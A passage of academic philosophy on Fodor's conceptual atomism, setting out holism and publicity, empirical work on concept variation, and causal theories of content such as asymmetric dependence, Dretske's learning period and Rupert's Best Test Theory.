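The explanation accounts for the contrast with living alone, which nobody relies on to identify bachelors. It is less clear that having only one way to identify something is enough to make a statement feel true by definition. A pupil whose only test for acids is litmus paper doesn't usually think that "acids turn litmus red" is true by definition. Fodor could answer that she assumes chemists have other tests. But then the feeling depends on whether a person can conceive of another test, and a defender of analyticity will say that nobody can do so for bachelors because "bachelor" means *unmarried man*. Both sides therefore predict the same intuition. Fodor has shown that it isn't good evidence for analyticity, but he hasn't shown that there is no analyticity.

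### If nobody shares a concept

Fodor's confidence that holism is false rests on publicity, the requirement that different people, and one person at different times, can have the same concept. He wants it to turn out that he and Aristotle both have FOOD, and that he and Einstein both have TRIANGLE in spite of the difference in their mathematics. The argument from publicity runs as follows:

1. If holism is true, two people share a concept only if they share all their beliefs and inferences.
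2. No two people share all their beliefs and inferences.
3. A psychological law about people who want water, or who believe that dogs bite, covers two people only if they share the concepts involved.
4. So if holism is true, no such law covers more than one person.

On the holist's view, even one person does not keep the same concepts for long. Suppose Maya wonders whether dogs dream and then decides that they do. Her beliefs have changed, so the content of her concept DOG has changed too, and what she has decided is not quite what she was wondering about. Her brother cannot disagree with her either. When he says that dogs don't dream, the difference in their beliefs guarantees that he means something else by "dogs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other things that holism would rule out, including informative communication, since two people who meant the same things would already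 have to agree about everything.

The first premise is the weakest. Even if everything a person believes helps to determine what she means, it doesn't follow that every difference in belief makes a difference to meaning. A student's grade may depend on her marks in all her exams, but two students with different marks can get the same grade. According to the encyclopedia, the troublesome kind of holism requires the function from what determines meaning to meaning to be one-to-one, and arguments against atomism and molecularism don't show that it is. Jackman, in *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, similarly says that a term's meaning can depend partly on its inferential role without being identical to that role.

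This is a promising way out, but it gives up holism as Devitt's argument defines it, on which inferences constitute meaning and don't merely help to determine it. It also needs a theory of which differences in belief don't affect meaning, just as the grading scheme specifies which differences in marks don't affect the grade. Such a theory is close to what Fodor was demanding of molecularists.

Some holists keep the close tie between inference and meaning but change whose inferences count. If the relevant inferences are those that a community endorses, Maya and her brother can mean the same thing by "dog" while disagreeing. The encyclopedia objects that some expert changes their mind about something every day, and on a holistic view that change would spread to the meaning of every word in the language. Others appeal to the inferences that people *should* make, which are more stable. But if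 these include every inference that preserves truth, they can still change. The inference that gold is worth less per ounce than platinum stops being correct when the price of gold rises above that of platinum, and it would be strange if this changed the meaning of "Susan loves gold".

### Are similar concepts enough?

The most popular reply is that nobody needs identical concepts. Maya and her brother agree about nearly everything to do with dogs, so their concepts of dogs are very similar, and perhaps psychology and conversation require only that similarity. Gilbert Harman, for example, treats sameness of meaning between two people as the kind of similarity that a good translation preserves.

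Fodor asks what makes two people's concepts similar. Suppose that two people agree that George Washington was the first American president and that he cut down a cherry tree, but only one of them thinks that he wore false teeth. The holist says that their concepts of Washington are similar because they share most of their beliefs about him. If they literally share the belief about the cherry tree, then some of their contents are identical, including the content of CHERRY TREE, and the holist still relies on identity of content. If their beliefs about the cherry tree are only similar, the holist has explained one similarity of content by appealing to another, which leaves similarity unexplained. Switching to degrees of confidence doesn't help, because saying that one person is 95% sure of something and another is 98% sure of it still assumes that their beliefs have the same content.

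Paul Churchland, a philosopher who draws on neuroscience, tried to avoid the dilemma by treating concepts as positions in a space. In a simplified example, each dimension stands for a feature of a face, such as the width of the nose, and nearby positions represent similar faces. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that this only restates the problem, because two people's positions are comparable only if their spaces have the same dimensions. They imagine one person who thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another who has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second's lacks, and the theory provides no way to determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

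Churchland's answer relied on work by Laakso and Cottrell, who had devised a measure of similarity between neural networks with different inputs and different numbers of units. Fodor and Lepore object that he has confused two kinds of space. The dimensions in Laakso and Cottrell's measure correspond to neurons, whereas the dimensions of a semantic space correspond to properties that the thinker represents. A mathematical match between patterns of activity in two brains does not show that the patterns mean similar things. Showing that would require a separate argument, including some account of what gives the patterns their meaning.

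Fodor and Lepore also ask what gives the dimensions themselves their content. It can't be their positions in a further space, because the same question would arise about that space's dimensions. Churchland answers that causal relations to the world do it. Fodor and Lepore then ask why, if red things can give a dimension its content by causing activity along it, dogs can't do the same for DOG. This doesn't prove that dogs can, since colours may be easier to detect than dogs, but it shows that Churchland has no objection in principle to the kind of explanation that atomists offer.

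Fodor and Lepore also argue that similar contents would be useless even if someone could define them. Zircons are similar to diamonds, but a person who wants a diamond may not want a zircon. People usually explain an action by saying that the agent wanted something, believed that doing something else was the only way to get it, and so tried to do it. Such an explanation fails if what the agent wanted was merely similar to what she believed she could get.

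This argument is weaker than it looks. Holism allows one person's thoughts at a single moment to share contents, because they all belong to the same set of beliefs. So the diamond-buyer can want a diamond and believe, in the same sense of "diamond", that the shop sells them. The general principle that people try to get what they want can then be true of everybody, because it applies to each person using that person's own contents. Holism can't so easily account for a law that involves a particular content, such as the one about thirsty people and water.

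For laws of that kind, holists can use sameness of reference to explain similarity of content. Block and others distinguish "narrow" content, which depends on inferential role, from "wide" content, which is something like reference. Two people's narrow contents are similar if most of their inferences match, and inferences match if they have the same wide content. This account handles the false-teeth case well, because both people's beliefs about the cherry tree are about the same things. But the holist now needs a theory of reference that is not itself holistic, and so needs something like Fodor's. Fodor and Lepore add that somebody must explain what keeps the two kinds of content together. If they are independent, it is unclear why a symbol couldn't have the inferential role of "water" and refer to the number four.

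### Counting concepts of a finch

How much concepts vary from person to person is partly an empirical question. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how many versions of a common concept exist in the population. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each of them a single target, either one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. Participants saw 36 pairs of other items from the same list and chose which member of each pair was more similar to the target. Someone given "finch" might say whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants answered each question twice and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

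People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing. Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the people who had the same target into clusters. The model uses few clusters unless people's answers differ by more than their own inconsistency would explain. This produced 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The researchers estimated that the wider population has up to about 50 clusters for some concepts, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. The probability that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same cluster was roughly 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

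The participants had little idea of this. They tended to think that about two-thirds of people would agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

Similarity judgements have a well-known weakness, since things are similar in some respects and not in others. Two people who know the same facts about penguins could give different answers to every question because one compares animals by where they live and the other by what kind of animal they are. The model would put them in different clusters, even though each answered consistently. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that the differences still indicate *some* underlying difference between people.

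Their second experiment avoids this problem. They had 16 people list adjectives for the animals and politicians, then asked 1,000 others yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart. Each of the 1,000 rated two animals or two politicians on 105 features, again answering every question twice. The model found 6 to 11 clusters for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians, close to the earlier figures. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues point out that some of this disagreement could be about what "graceful" means.

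An atomist can accept all these numbers and deny that the clusters correspond to different concepts. On this reading, the clusters sort people by what they believe about finches, or by what comes to mind when they think of them, and everybody's FINCH still refers to finches. The results for politicians make this reading attractive, because politicians produced the most clusters even though a difference in reference is least plausible for them. Someone who finds Donald Trump interesting and someone who doesn't are disagreeing about the same man. To find differences in reference, experimenters would have to ask people which birds they count as finches, and they didn't do so in either experiment.

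A holist will say that the atomist has simply given these differences in concepts another name. If a concept is what explains how a person sorts, compares and reasons, then people who do these things differently have different concepts. But if any difference in belief produces a different concept, as some holists believe, there should be as many versions of FINCH as there are people, and Marti and colleagues say their results do not support the idea that every use of a concept is idiosyncratic. The holist can answer that 36 comparisons are too few to separate everyone, and Marti and colleagues do expect that more questions would reveal more variation.

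Holists who rely on similarity would face the question about the cherry tree again if they used clusters like these to measure it. Two people's answers about finches match only if "whale" and "penguin" mean the same to both of them, and the analysis assumes that they do.

### Does Fodor's own theory make concepts public?

The atomist's reading of these results relies on shared reference, but for Fodor a concept also includes the mental symbol that carries the content. This is how he distinguishes WATER from H2O. Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, argues that people can't share concepts understood in this way, and that Fodor's account therefore violates his own publicity requirement.

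Maya's brain and her brother's may store a symbol quite differently, which raises the question of what makes it the same symbol in both. Fodor suggests that this depends on how the symbol functions in thinking. But DOG's function in Maya's thinking includes the inferences she draws with it, and her brother draws different ones. If all of those inferences count, no two people have the same symbol, and if only some count, Fodor needs a principled way of saying which.

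Fodor could answer that psychological laws require only that people share contents, and that the symbols may differ. This works well enough for thirsty people and water, but less well for a reader who wants to meet George Orwell and hears that Eric Blair is in the next room. A law stated only in terms of what her thoughts refer to predicts that she will go next door, but she won't unless she knows that Blair is Orwell. Fodor can treat her as an exception, since psychological laws allow for exceptions and people who have two names for someone they care about usually know that both refer to the same person. The strength of this answer depends on how often people have two symbols for one thing without realising it.

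## From causal correlation to a single referent

If DOG has no parts, and its links to other concepts don't determine its meaning, something else has to connect it to dogs. Baker (1991) explains in *Has content been naturalized?* that Fodor wants a naturalistic and atomistic account of that connection. Causation is the obvious candidate.

Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* starts with the simplest causal theory, on which a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that instances of the property cause the symbol. This theory faces the disjunction problem. Foxes at dusk also cause DOG, so the theory would not count Maya's mistake about the fox as a mistake.

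If Maya reliably takes foxes at dusk for dogs, the connection between those foxes and DOG is as regular as the connection between dogs and DOG, so the fox she saw can't be dismissed as an accidental cause of DOG. Fodor accepts this. Greenberg (2010) points out in *Thoughts Without Masters* that Fodor's own theory would be unnecessary if only correct uses of a symbol fell under laws. Unlike the basic laws of physics, these laws hold only other things being equal, each concerns a single person's symbol, and learning or injury can end them.

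Many causes of a symbol involve no error. If somebody asks Maya "What kind of animal is Fido?", the question causes DOG, although there is no dog in sight and she hasn't mistaken anything for one. On the simple theory, DOG now means *dog, fox at dusk or question about Fido*. Fodor calls a symbol "robust" when it keeps its meaning despite such varied causes, and he thinks robustness distinguishes symbols from natural signs. Smoke isn't robust, because it carries information about whatever reliably produces it.

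An obvious repair is to describe a situation in which only dogs cause DOG, and let the causes there fix its meaning. Good light and a clear view would exclude the fox. But the question about Fido still arises in good light, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two further objections from Fodor. If only dogs in good light cause DOG in this situation, it could mean *dog in good light*. And even if DOG means *dog* when the light is good, the theorist has to explain why it still means *dog* at dusk and not *dog or fox*.

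### Dretske's learning period

The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a more sophisticated account in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He took the idea of information from the mathematical theory of communication. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is a dog only if the probability that it is a dog, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. A signal can't carry false information in this sense. If Maya's DOG sometimes occurs in response to foxes, its occurrence doesn't carry the information that there is a dog. At most, it carries the information that there is a dog or a fox.

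Dretske made room for error by distinguishing the period when a person learns a concept from the period afterwards. While Maya is learning, a teacher shows her real dogs in good light and keeps away foxes, stuffed dogs and anything else that might confuse her. DOG comes to have the function of responding to dogs. The training is then over, and any later occurrence of DOG in response to a fox is false.

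Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops. Children use words both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before their usage becomes consistent, and adults go on correcting themselves. Dretske might accept a vague boundary, as most people do between childhood and adulthood. Fodor's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose Maya finishes her training at noon and sees a fox at one o'clock, which triggers DOG. If she had seen the same fox at eleven, it would have triggered DOG then as well. So her training seems to have given her a symbol that responds to dogs or foxes, and no fox triggered it during training only because none turned up.

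A naturalist can't explain where content comes from by citing the teacher's intention to teach her about dogs, because that intention already has content. Dretske could instead say that only what actually happened in training counts, but then two children with the same dispositions could have concepts with different contents because a fox happened to walk past one of them on the last morning. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, likewise concludes that the appeal to learning fails to show how misrepresentation is possible.

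History can still play a smaller part. Artiga (2012) describes Jesse Prinz's theory as combining Dretske's approach with Fodor's. On this theory, for DOG to mean *dog*, dogs must covary with it as a matter of law and must also be its "incipient cause", roughly whatever led the person to form the concept. Fodor's own solution does not rely on training or origins.

### Laws that depend on other laws

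Fodor's idea, which he published in 1987 and refined in *A Theory of Content* (1990), is that some of the laws governing a symbol are more basic than others. A symbol S means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If anything else causes S, the law by which it does so depends on the law that Xs cause S, and the law about Xs does not depend on it in return.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It is not a matter of which connection came first.

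Fodor usually tests for dependence by asking what would happen if a law did not hold. Maya's symbol DOG has at least three kinds of cause, and each row of the table below shows what would happen, on his account, if one of the laws did not hold.

| Law that is broken | Do dogs still cause DOG? | Do foxes at dusk? | Does the Fido question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs cause DOG | No | No | No |
| Foxes at dusk cause DOG | Yes | No | Yes |
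| The Fido question causes DOG | Yes | Yes | No |

Better eyesight would break the law about foxes. Maya would stop confusing foxes with dogs, but dogs would still cause DOG. The law about the question would break if she had never learned that Fido is a dog. The law about dogs would break if DOG responded to teapots instead. A fox at dusk doesn't look like a teapot, so it would no longer cause DOG, and the question about Fido would make her think of something else. So the other laws depend on the law about dogs, which doesn't depend on them.

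The same test excludes *dog or fox*. Suppose it is a law that dogs or foxes cause DOG. With better eyesight, foxes would no longer cause DOG, so this law would fail, but the law that dogs cause DOG would still hold. If dogs stopped causing DOG, however, both laws would fail.

Under the third condition, one law depends on another only if breaking the second now would break the first now. The condition is needed because one connection often arises from another. Food makes a dog salivate, and after training a bell does too. The bell has this effect only because food had it first, but salivation doesn't mean *food*. Similarly, someone might come to apply DOG to dogs only through observing foxes, and DOG still would not mean *fox*.

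Fodor says that dependence between laws is a basic fact that needs no analysis, but he often explains it by comparing possible worlds, and so do his critics. He requires that some world in which only dogs cause DOG be closer to ours than any world in which other things cause DOG and dogs don't. He can't require that dogs cause DOG in every world where anything does, because in some worlds, such as those in which DOG means *fox*, foxes cause DOG and dogs don't.

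Boghossian thinks this removes an advantage that Fodor claimed over his rivals. Fodor had criticised them for assuming that there is a special situation in which only dogs cause DOG, but his own theory now refers to such a situation, the closest world in which dogs are the only cause. Fodor replied that his rivals need this situation to be possible under the actual laws of nature and that he doesn't, because it is an actual law that foxes at dusk cause DOG. Boghossian grants the difference but argues that it doesn't help with the hardest cases, in which nobody could ever tell two kinds of thing apart.

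### Electrodes, drugs and milk

A surgeon with an electrode might trigger the pattern of brain activity that is Maya's DOG. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised this possibility as an objection to Fodor, along with blows to the head, hallucinogenic drugs and brain tumours. If dogs stopped causing DOG, the electrode would presumably still work, since it acts directly on the neurons. So the law connecting the electrode to DOG doesn't depend on the law connecting dogs to DOG, and DOG fails the second condition. Nearly every pattern of brain activity must have some artificial cause of this kind. If so, almost no human symbol meets Fodor's conditions, and his theory assigns content to almost none of them.

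Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, replies on Fodor's behalf that electrodes and drugs are only secondary causes. A drug could not trigger COW in someone who had never encountered a cow and didn't know what it was like to see one, so the drug's power depends on the connection with cows. But this dependence concerns only how the person acquired the symbol. Once the neurons are in place, an electrode can trigger COW without cows, and Fodor's third condition excludes facts about origins.

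Fodor might say instead that, without the connection to dogs, the pattern would no longer be the symbol DOG. But he cannot give this reply, because the theory must identify symbols by their physical form to explain their meaning without presupposing it. He would do better to restrict the second condition to causes that work through perception or thought, since the electrode bypasses both. The restriction seems reasonable, but he would have to state it without mentioning content, and "thought" in the relevant sense involves states with content.

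Even with that restriction, some causes work through thought but don't resemble what the symbol means. Uslu discusses an objection by the philosophers Aytekin and Sayan, who compare how horses and milk cause COW. A horse can cause COW because it looks rather like a cow, so if cows stopped causing COW, horses plausibly would too. Milk doesn't look like a cow, so it could apparently go on causing COW even if cows stopped doing so.

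Uslu answers that milk is historically connected with cows, since nobody would know about cows' milk if cows had never existed. That is true, but it is again the wrong sort of dependence. The association between milk and COW is now in the person's memory and might survive even if cows no longer triggered the symbol.

### Things that nobody can tell apart

The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which chemists once could not distinguish. Consider a jeweller of that period and her concept JADE. If JADE means *jadeite*, the law that nephrite causes JADE must depend on the law that jadeite causes JADE, but not the reverse. Yet the two minerals affect her in the same way, so anything that stops one from causing JADE will also stop the other. The dependence is therefore symmetric, so JADE cannot mean *jadeite*, and the same reasoning rules out *nephrite*. The encyclopedia entry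 argues that *jade* fails too, because breaking either law would also break the law that jade causes JADE. The theory then cannot identify any content for JADE, although the jeweller could obviously think about jade.

The most famous example of this kind is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth. Putnam imagined a distant planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants drink it and call it "water". Before modern chemistry, nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from H2O. Most philosophers nevertheless agree with Putnam that people on Earth were thinking about H2O and those on Twin Earth about XYZ. If a glass of XYZ had reached Earth, an Earthling who thought "that's water" would have been mistaken.

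Fodor's theory should therefore imply that WATER on Earth means H2O. But XYZ would cause an Earthling's WATER just as readily as H2O does, so the dependence again looks symmetric. Fodor answers that people intend to use "water" only for stuff of the same kind as their local samples, so an Earthling would apply "water" to XYZ only because she can't tell it from H2O. If she could distinguish them and her intentions stayed the same, she would stop applying the word to XYZ but still apply it to H2O. Her intentions would have to change as well for her to apply it only to XYZ, so the dependence is asymmetric after all.

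The reply is more convincing about words than about mental symbols. People can decide how to use a word, but, as Greenberg notes in another connection, they have no such control over their mental representations. The reply also assumes that the person could tell the two liquids apart in some possible situation. Boghossian describes a substance, ABC, for which this isn't true. ABC is a different kind of substance from H2O, but it behaves differently only in gravitational fields like those inside black holes, where no human could survive long enough to make a measurement. In every situation that a person could be in, ABC would cause WATER if H2O would. Boghossian sees nothing in physics that forbids such a substance, and he thinks "water" clearly wouldn't refer to it.

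Fodor tried to exclude ABC by adding that some occurrences of a symbol must *actually* have been caused by the thing it means. If all the ABC is on Pluto, it has never caused an occurrence of WATER, so WATER can't mean ABC. Boghossian replies with a version of the story in which lakes and rivers contain traces of ABC. ABC then sometimes causes WATER and so meets the condition, but it is still only an impurity in the water, as iron pyrites is in samples of gold. The condition also creates a difficulty for simple concepts of things that don't exist, such as unicorns, which can't have caused anything. Fodor later withdrew the condition.

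In 1994 he said instead that XYZ is impossible under the actual laws of nature, and that other twin cases do happen but are accidents that psychology can treat as exceptions. Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, tests this with an example that supposes XYZ is possible. Two communities live in different parts of a wood before modern chemistry. One has only H2O and the other only XYZ, and nobody can travel between them. Smith, from one community, and his twin, from the other, have the same dispositions to use WATER, so a theory that relies only on dispositions assigns them the same content.

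Fodor suggested that Smith's WATER means H2O if he really couldn't reach any XYZ in his lifetime, but means something disjunctive if XYZ is nearby and he hasn't come across it. Aydede objects that this restricts which possibilities count, and he sees no basis for the restriction in a theory on which content depends on what *would* cause a symbol. Fodor also can't apply the restriction generally if UNICORN is a simple symbol, because nobody can really meet a unicorn either.

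Aydede concludes that theories like Fodor's must assign both twins the content *H2O or XYZ*, and suggests that this may be a welcome result. The position is consistent, but it implies that Smith would make no mistake if he thought "that's water" about a glass of XYZ. Putnam's example leads most people to think he would be mistaken. The purpose of asymmetric dependence was to avoid this kind of disjunctive content.

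### Does meaning explain the dependence?

Even where the dependence seems to run the right way, one can ask why. DOG is a pattern of activity in Maya's neurons. Many things ought to be able to produce that pattern, and it would be odd if foxes could do so only because dogs can. The likely explanation is that DOG means *dog* and that foxes look like dogs to her. But Fodor was supposed to explain why DOG means *dog*. If DOG's meaning explains the dependence, the dependence can't also give DOG its meaning. Several philosophers have made this objection, among them William Seager, and Adams and Aizawa.

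Fodor can reply that his conditions mention only laws and the relations between them. People's intentions about how to use words may well help keep those relations in place, but he suggests that the relations constitute the meaning, whatever keeps them in place. This is not circular as a definition. A doctor can define fever as a body temperature above 38°C without mentioning infection, even if infections cause most fevers.

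But the theory is also meant to explain how meaning could arise in a world that had none, so at least some symbols must stand in these relations before they mean anything. It is hard to see what would establish the relations. The resemblance between foxes and dogs explains why both cause DOG, but it doesn't by itself explain why the law connecting dogs to DOG should be more basic than the law connecting foxes to it.

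Greenberg suggests that the theory seems plausible because two claims are easy to confuse. Almost anyone would agree that foxes cause DOG only because DOG *means* dog. Fodor claims that foxes cause DOG only because dogs *cause* DOG. Those who already accept his theory will think the two claims are equivalent, but nobody else has a reason to, and the obvious truth of the first is no evidence for the second.

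### What a sufficient condition has to do

Fodor's general answer to objections about actual human symbols is that he claims only that his conditions are *sufficient* for meaning. A symbol that met them would have the meaning his theory assigns it, even if no symbol in anyone's head meets them. "I get to stipulate the counterfactuals", he writes. So if electrodes prevent Maya's DOG from meeting the conditions, DOG must get its meaning in some other way, and the theory is still true.

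In *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, Greenberg rejects this defence for three reasons. The first is that a sufficient condition has consequences for actual cases. If Maya's DOG means *dog* but meets Fodor's conditions for meaning something else, such as *fox*, his theory is false, however modestly he stated it.

He also argues that stipulation makes the problem of error too easy to solve. Suppose somebody proposes that a law determines meaning if it has Z, where Z is any property she likes. If she can stipulate her cases, she can describe a person for whom the law about dogs has Z and the law about foxes lacks it. She has "allowed for error" without explaining anything, because the difficulty was to find a property that separates the right causes from the wrong ones in real people and could plausibly be relevant to meaning.

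Finally, Fodor himself supports the theory with actual cases when he argues that, in real linguistic practice, applying a word to things is more basic than its other uses. If such cases can support the theory, they can also count against it.

These points seem right, but they aren't equally serious. The electrode case shows at most that human symbols don't meet Fodor's conditions. It gives no example of a symbol that meets them and has the wrong meaning, so strictly speaking it doesn't refute his claim that the conditions are sufficient. But if human symbols never meet the conditions, then the conditions can't explain how anybody thinks about dogs, which is the kind of thing we wanted a theory of content to explain.

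Greenberg then argues that the dependence generally fails in actual cases. His example is a person who systematically mistakes slow-moving comets for stars. Fodor would say that the law that comets cause her STAR depends on the law that stars do. Greenberg's argument runs as follows:

1. Laws of this kind hold because of some mechanism that connects the cause with the symbol.
2. Part of the mechanism connecting stars with STAR is outside the person. The stars have to send out light, for instance.
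3. So it is possible to break the law about stars by changing the stars, without changing the person.
4. This needn't affect how comets look to her. They will still cause STAR.
5. So the law about comets doesn't depend on the law about stars.

If an opaque cloud of dust surrounded every star, stars would no longer cause STAR in a person whose eyesight, beliefs and intentions were unchanged, but a slow comet still would. If dust surrounded the comets instead, stars would cause STAR and comets would not. In general, Greenberg says, one law depends asymmetrically on another only if its mechanism includes all of the other's mechanism and something more. The mechanisms for stars and comets overlap in the person's head, but each has a part outside the head that the other lacks.

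Fodor's laws hold only when other things are equal, so he could object that the dust merely interferes with the law, as a blindfold would, without abolishing it. Greenberg replies that some changes must count as removing a mechanism. If every change were mere interference, a law would still hold in a world that had no mechanism for it, which is absurd. Instead of dust, one could imagine a change in the stars' composition, or in the laws of optics, that keeps light from escaping the stars.

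If the stars looked different, people would probably soon learn to recognise them by their new appearance, and the stars would cause STAR again. This does not help a defender either, because Fodor's own third condition limits the test to what would cause STAR now, before anyone has had time to learn.

The argument is even stronger for connections between thoughts. Suppose thinking about Van Gogh makes someone think of stars, because of his painting of the night sky. No change to the stars will break this association, because it is entirely in her mind. Some changes to her won't break it either. If her eyesight became too poor to see points of light in the sky, stars would stop causing STAR, but Van Gogh would still remind her of them. The question about Fido is similar. According to the earlier table, if dogs no longer caused DOG, the question wouldn't either, but this assumed that the only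 way to break the law about dogs was to change what DOG responds to in general. If dogs suddenly became invisible, silent and odourless, Maya would still know what kind of animal Fido was.

Fodor's best remaining option is to say that the only relevant ways of breaking a law are those that change the person's use of the symbol and leave the outside world alone. This would restore the pattern in the table. But the restriction is hard to justify without saying that these are the changes that alter what the symbol means.

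### Rupert's Best Test Theory

Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) replaces dependence between laws with a count of what has actually happened in a person's life. It covers only simple symbols for natural kinds, such as dogs or gold, and only those whose reference the person hasn't fixed by an intention. Such a symbol refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. A kind's efficiency is the number of encounters in which it triggered the symbol, divided by the total number of encounters with it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a creature meets three kinds of thing, and they trigger one of its symbols at different rates:

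| Natural kind | Encounters | Encounters that triggered the symbol | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Second kind | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Third kind | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The symbol refers to the second kind, because that kind has the highest success rate. The first kind triggered the symbol more often in total, but only because the creature met it more often.

This deals well with several of the cases that trouble Fodor. Foxes trigger Maya's DOG at dusk but not in daylight, so if she sees foxes at all hours, their success rate will be lower than that of dogs. *Dog or fox* is not a candidate because it is not a natural kind. Electrodes are irrelevant to anyone who has never had one in her brain, because only what has actually caused a symbol counts, not what *would* cause it. (Rupert also avoids dispositions because he thinks they are holistic.) Drugs may be natural kinds,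 and some people take them, but a drug probably triggers different symbols on different occasions, so it isn't especially efficient at triggering any one of them. In the Twin Earth case, WATER refers to H2O because people on Earth have met H2O and never XYZ.

However, relying on actual encounters can make reference depend on a small sample, which Fodor's theory at least avoids. Suppose the first kind in the table is dogs, and the creature mistook two of the six for sheep. Suppose the second kind is foxes, and it met only three, all at dusk. Its symbol then refers to foxes, and its four seemingly correct identifications of dogs count as mistakes. More encounters would probably correct this, but until then the creature's thoughts are about foxes because it happened to meet them in bad light.

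Boghossian's traces of ABC would also cause trouble if some people had actually encountered them. H2O and ABC look alike, so they should trigger WATER at about the same rate, and a person's WATER would refer to whichever happened to have the slightly higher rate in that person's life. ABC's rarity doesn't matter because the theory compares rates, not totals, which is also how the creature's second kind became the referent.

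The encyclopedia entry raises a further problem. A small child may think of pigs whenever a parent asks what animal goes "oink, oink", yet often fail to recognise a real pig. If such questions count as a natural kind, perhaps a linguistic one, then on Rupert's theory the child's PIG refers to them. Rupert could reply that questions aren't natural kinds in the relevant sense. He may need the same answer for the patterns of light that dogs cast on the retina. Whenever Maya sees a dog and it triggers DOG, one of these patterns does too, so if we count only sight, dogs can never have a higher success rate than the patterns.

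## The object, its appearance or its parts

Fodor's theory has as much trouble as Rupert's with patterns of light on the retina. Maya confuses foxes with dogs, but she doesn't confuse dogs with the patterns they cast on her retina, and she has probably never thought about those patterns.

### If dogs looked different

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with an unrealistically simple case, in which dogs affect Maya only by producing one particular retinal pattern. The argument then runs as follows:

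1. It is a law that the pattern causes DOG.
2. If the pattern stopped causing DOG, dogs would stop causing it too, since they have no other way of affecting her.
3. If dogs came to look different, they would no longer produce the pattern, and so would no longer cause DOG. But the pattern would still cause DOG if anything else produced it.
4. So the law about dogs depends on the law about the pattern, and not the other way round.

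This dependence holds at a single time, as Fodor requires, so DOG means the retinal pattern under his conditions. When a fox at dusk produces the pattern and Maya thinks DOG, she is right, because the pattern is on her retina.

One could count only those ways of breaking a law that change Maya's use of the symbol, as suggested for Greenberg's comets. Step 3 then fails because it changes the dogs but not Maya. But any change in her use of DOG that stopped dogs from causing it would also have to stop the pattern from causing it. Neither law could then be broken without breaking the other, so DOG would mean neither dogs nor the pattern.

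Fodor replies that real concepts don't depend on a single pattern. What a dog looks like varies with its breed, its grooming, the angle and the light, and Maya can also recognise dogs by their barking or infer from a chewed slipper that one is nearby. If DOG meant something at the surface of her body, it would have to mean a long disjunction: this pattern, or that one, or this sound, and so on. The list is open-ended, since she can always learn another sign of dogs, and its members have little in common except their connection with dogs. Fodor concludes that a law connects dogs with DOG, but no law connects the whole list with it.

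Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge both of Fodor's reasons for thinking that his theory avoids contents of this kind. It is doubtful whether the list is open-ended. Maya may learn new signs of dogs next year, but Fodor's third condition concerns only what would cause DOG now, and her brain now responds to some fixed, if enormous, range of stimulation. Fodor could say that laws don't concern such miscellaneous collections, but he also needs a law about doorknobs, which have little in common physically.

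Even if Fodor is right about the list, his theory needs a basic law that all the others depend on, and the encyclopedia entry argues that there may not be one. If dogs came to look, sound and smell different, the law about dogs would fail, but all the old patterns would still cause DOG. So the laws about the patterns don't depend on the law about dogs. The law about dogs doesn't depend on any one of those laws either, since Maya could stop responding to dogs in profile and still respond to barking. The law about a doggish look also doesn't depend on the law about a doggish sound. Fodor's reply may therefore keep DOG from meaning a retinal pattern, but only by leaving it with no meaning at all under his conditions. The same would be true of any symbol that the world affects through several senses.

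### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

A causal theorist could ask how probable a symbol is when dogs are present, or how probable dogs are when the symbol occurs, instead of asking what would happen if a law failed, which may be a mistake. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines whether any theory that uses only causes and probabilities can exclude both the foxes and the retinal patterns. It considers perceptual beliefs, such as Maya's belief that something is a dog. The probabilities have to be objective and not degrees of confidence, since a state of confidence already has content.

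One of their theories resembles Rupert's without the restriction to natural kinds. If B is the occurrence of the belief and X is a candidate for its content, the theory says:

**The content is X if and only if Pr(B | X) > Pr(B | Y) for every rival candidate Y.**

Pr(B | X) is the probability that the belief occurs, given X. Suppose Maya looks around on 1,000 occasions. There is a dog on 100 of them, a fox on another 100, and neither on the rest. A doggish pattern reaches her retina on 90 of the dog occasions and 20 of the fox occasions. She forms the belief on 90% of the occasions when the pattern is there, and never without it.

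| Candidate X | Occasions with X | Of these, occasions with the belief | Pr(B given X) | Pr(X given B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Fox | 100 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Dog or fox | 200 | 99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Doggish retinal pattern | 110 | 99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The theory deals well with the fox. Dogs score higher than foxes, and higher than the disjunction, because the foxes bring its average down. But the retinal pattern scores highest of all, and changing the numbers won't help. The figure for dogs is itself an average of the belief's probability with the pattern and its probability without it, weighted by how often dogs produce the pattern:

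**Pr(B | dog) = (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.81**

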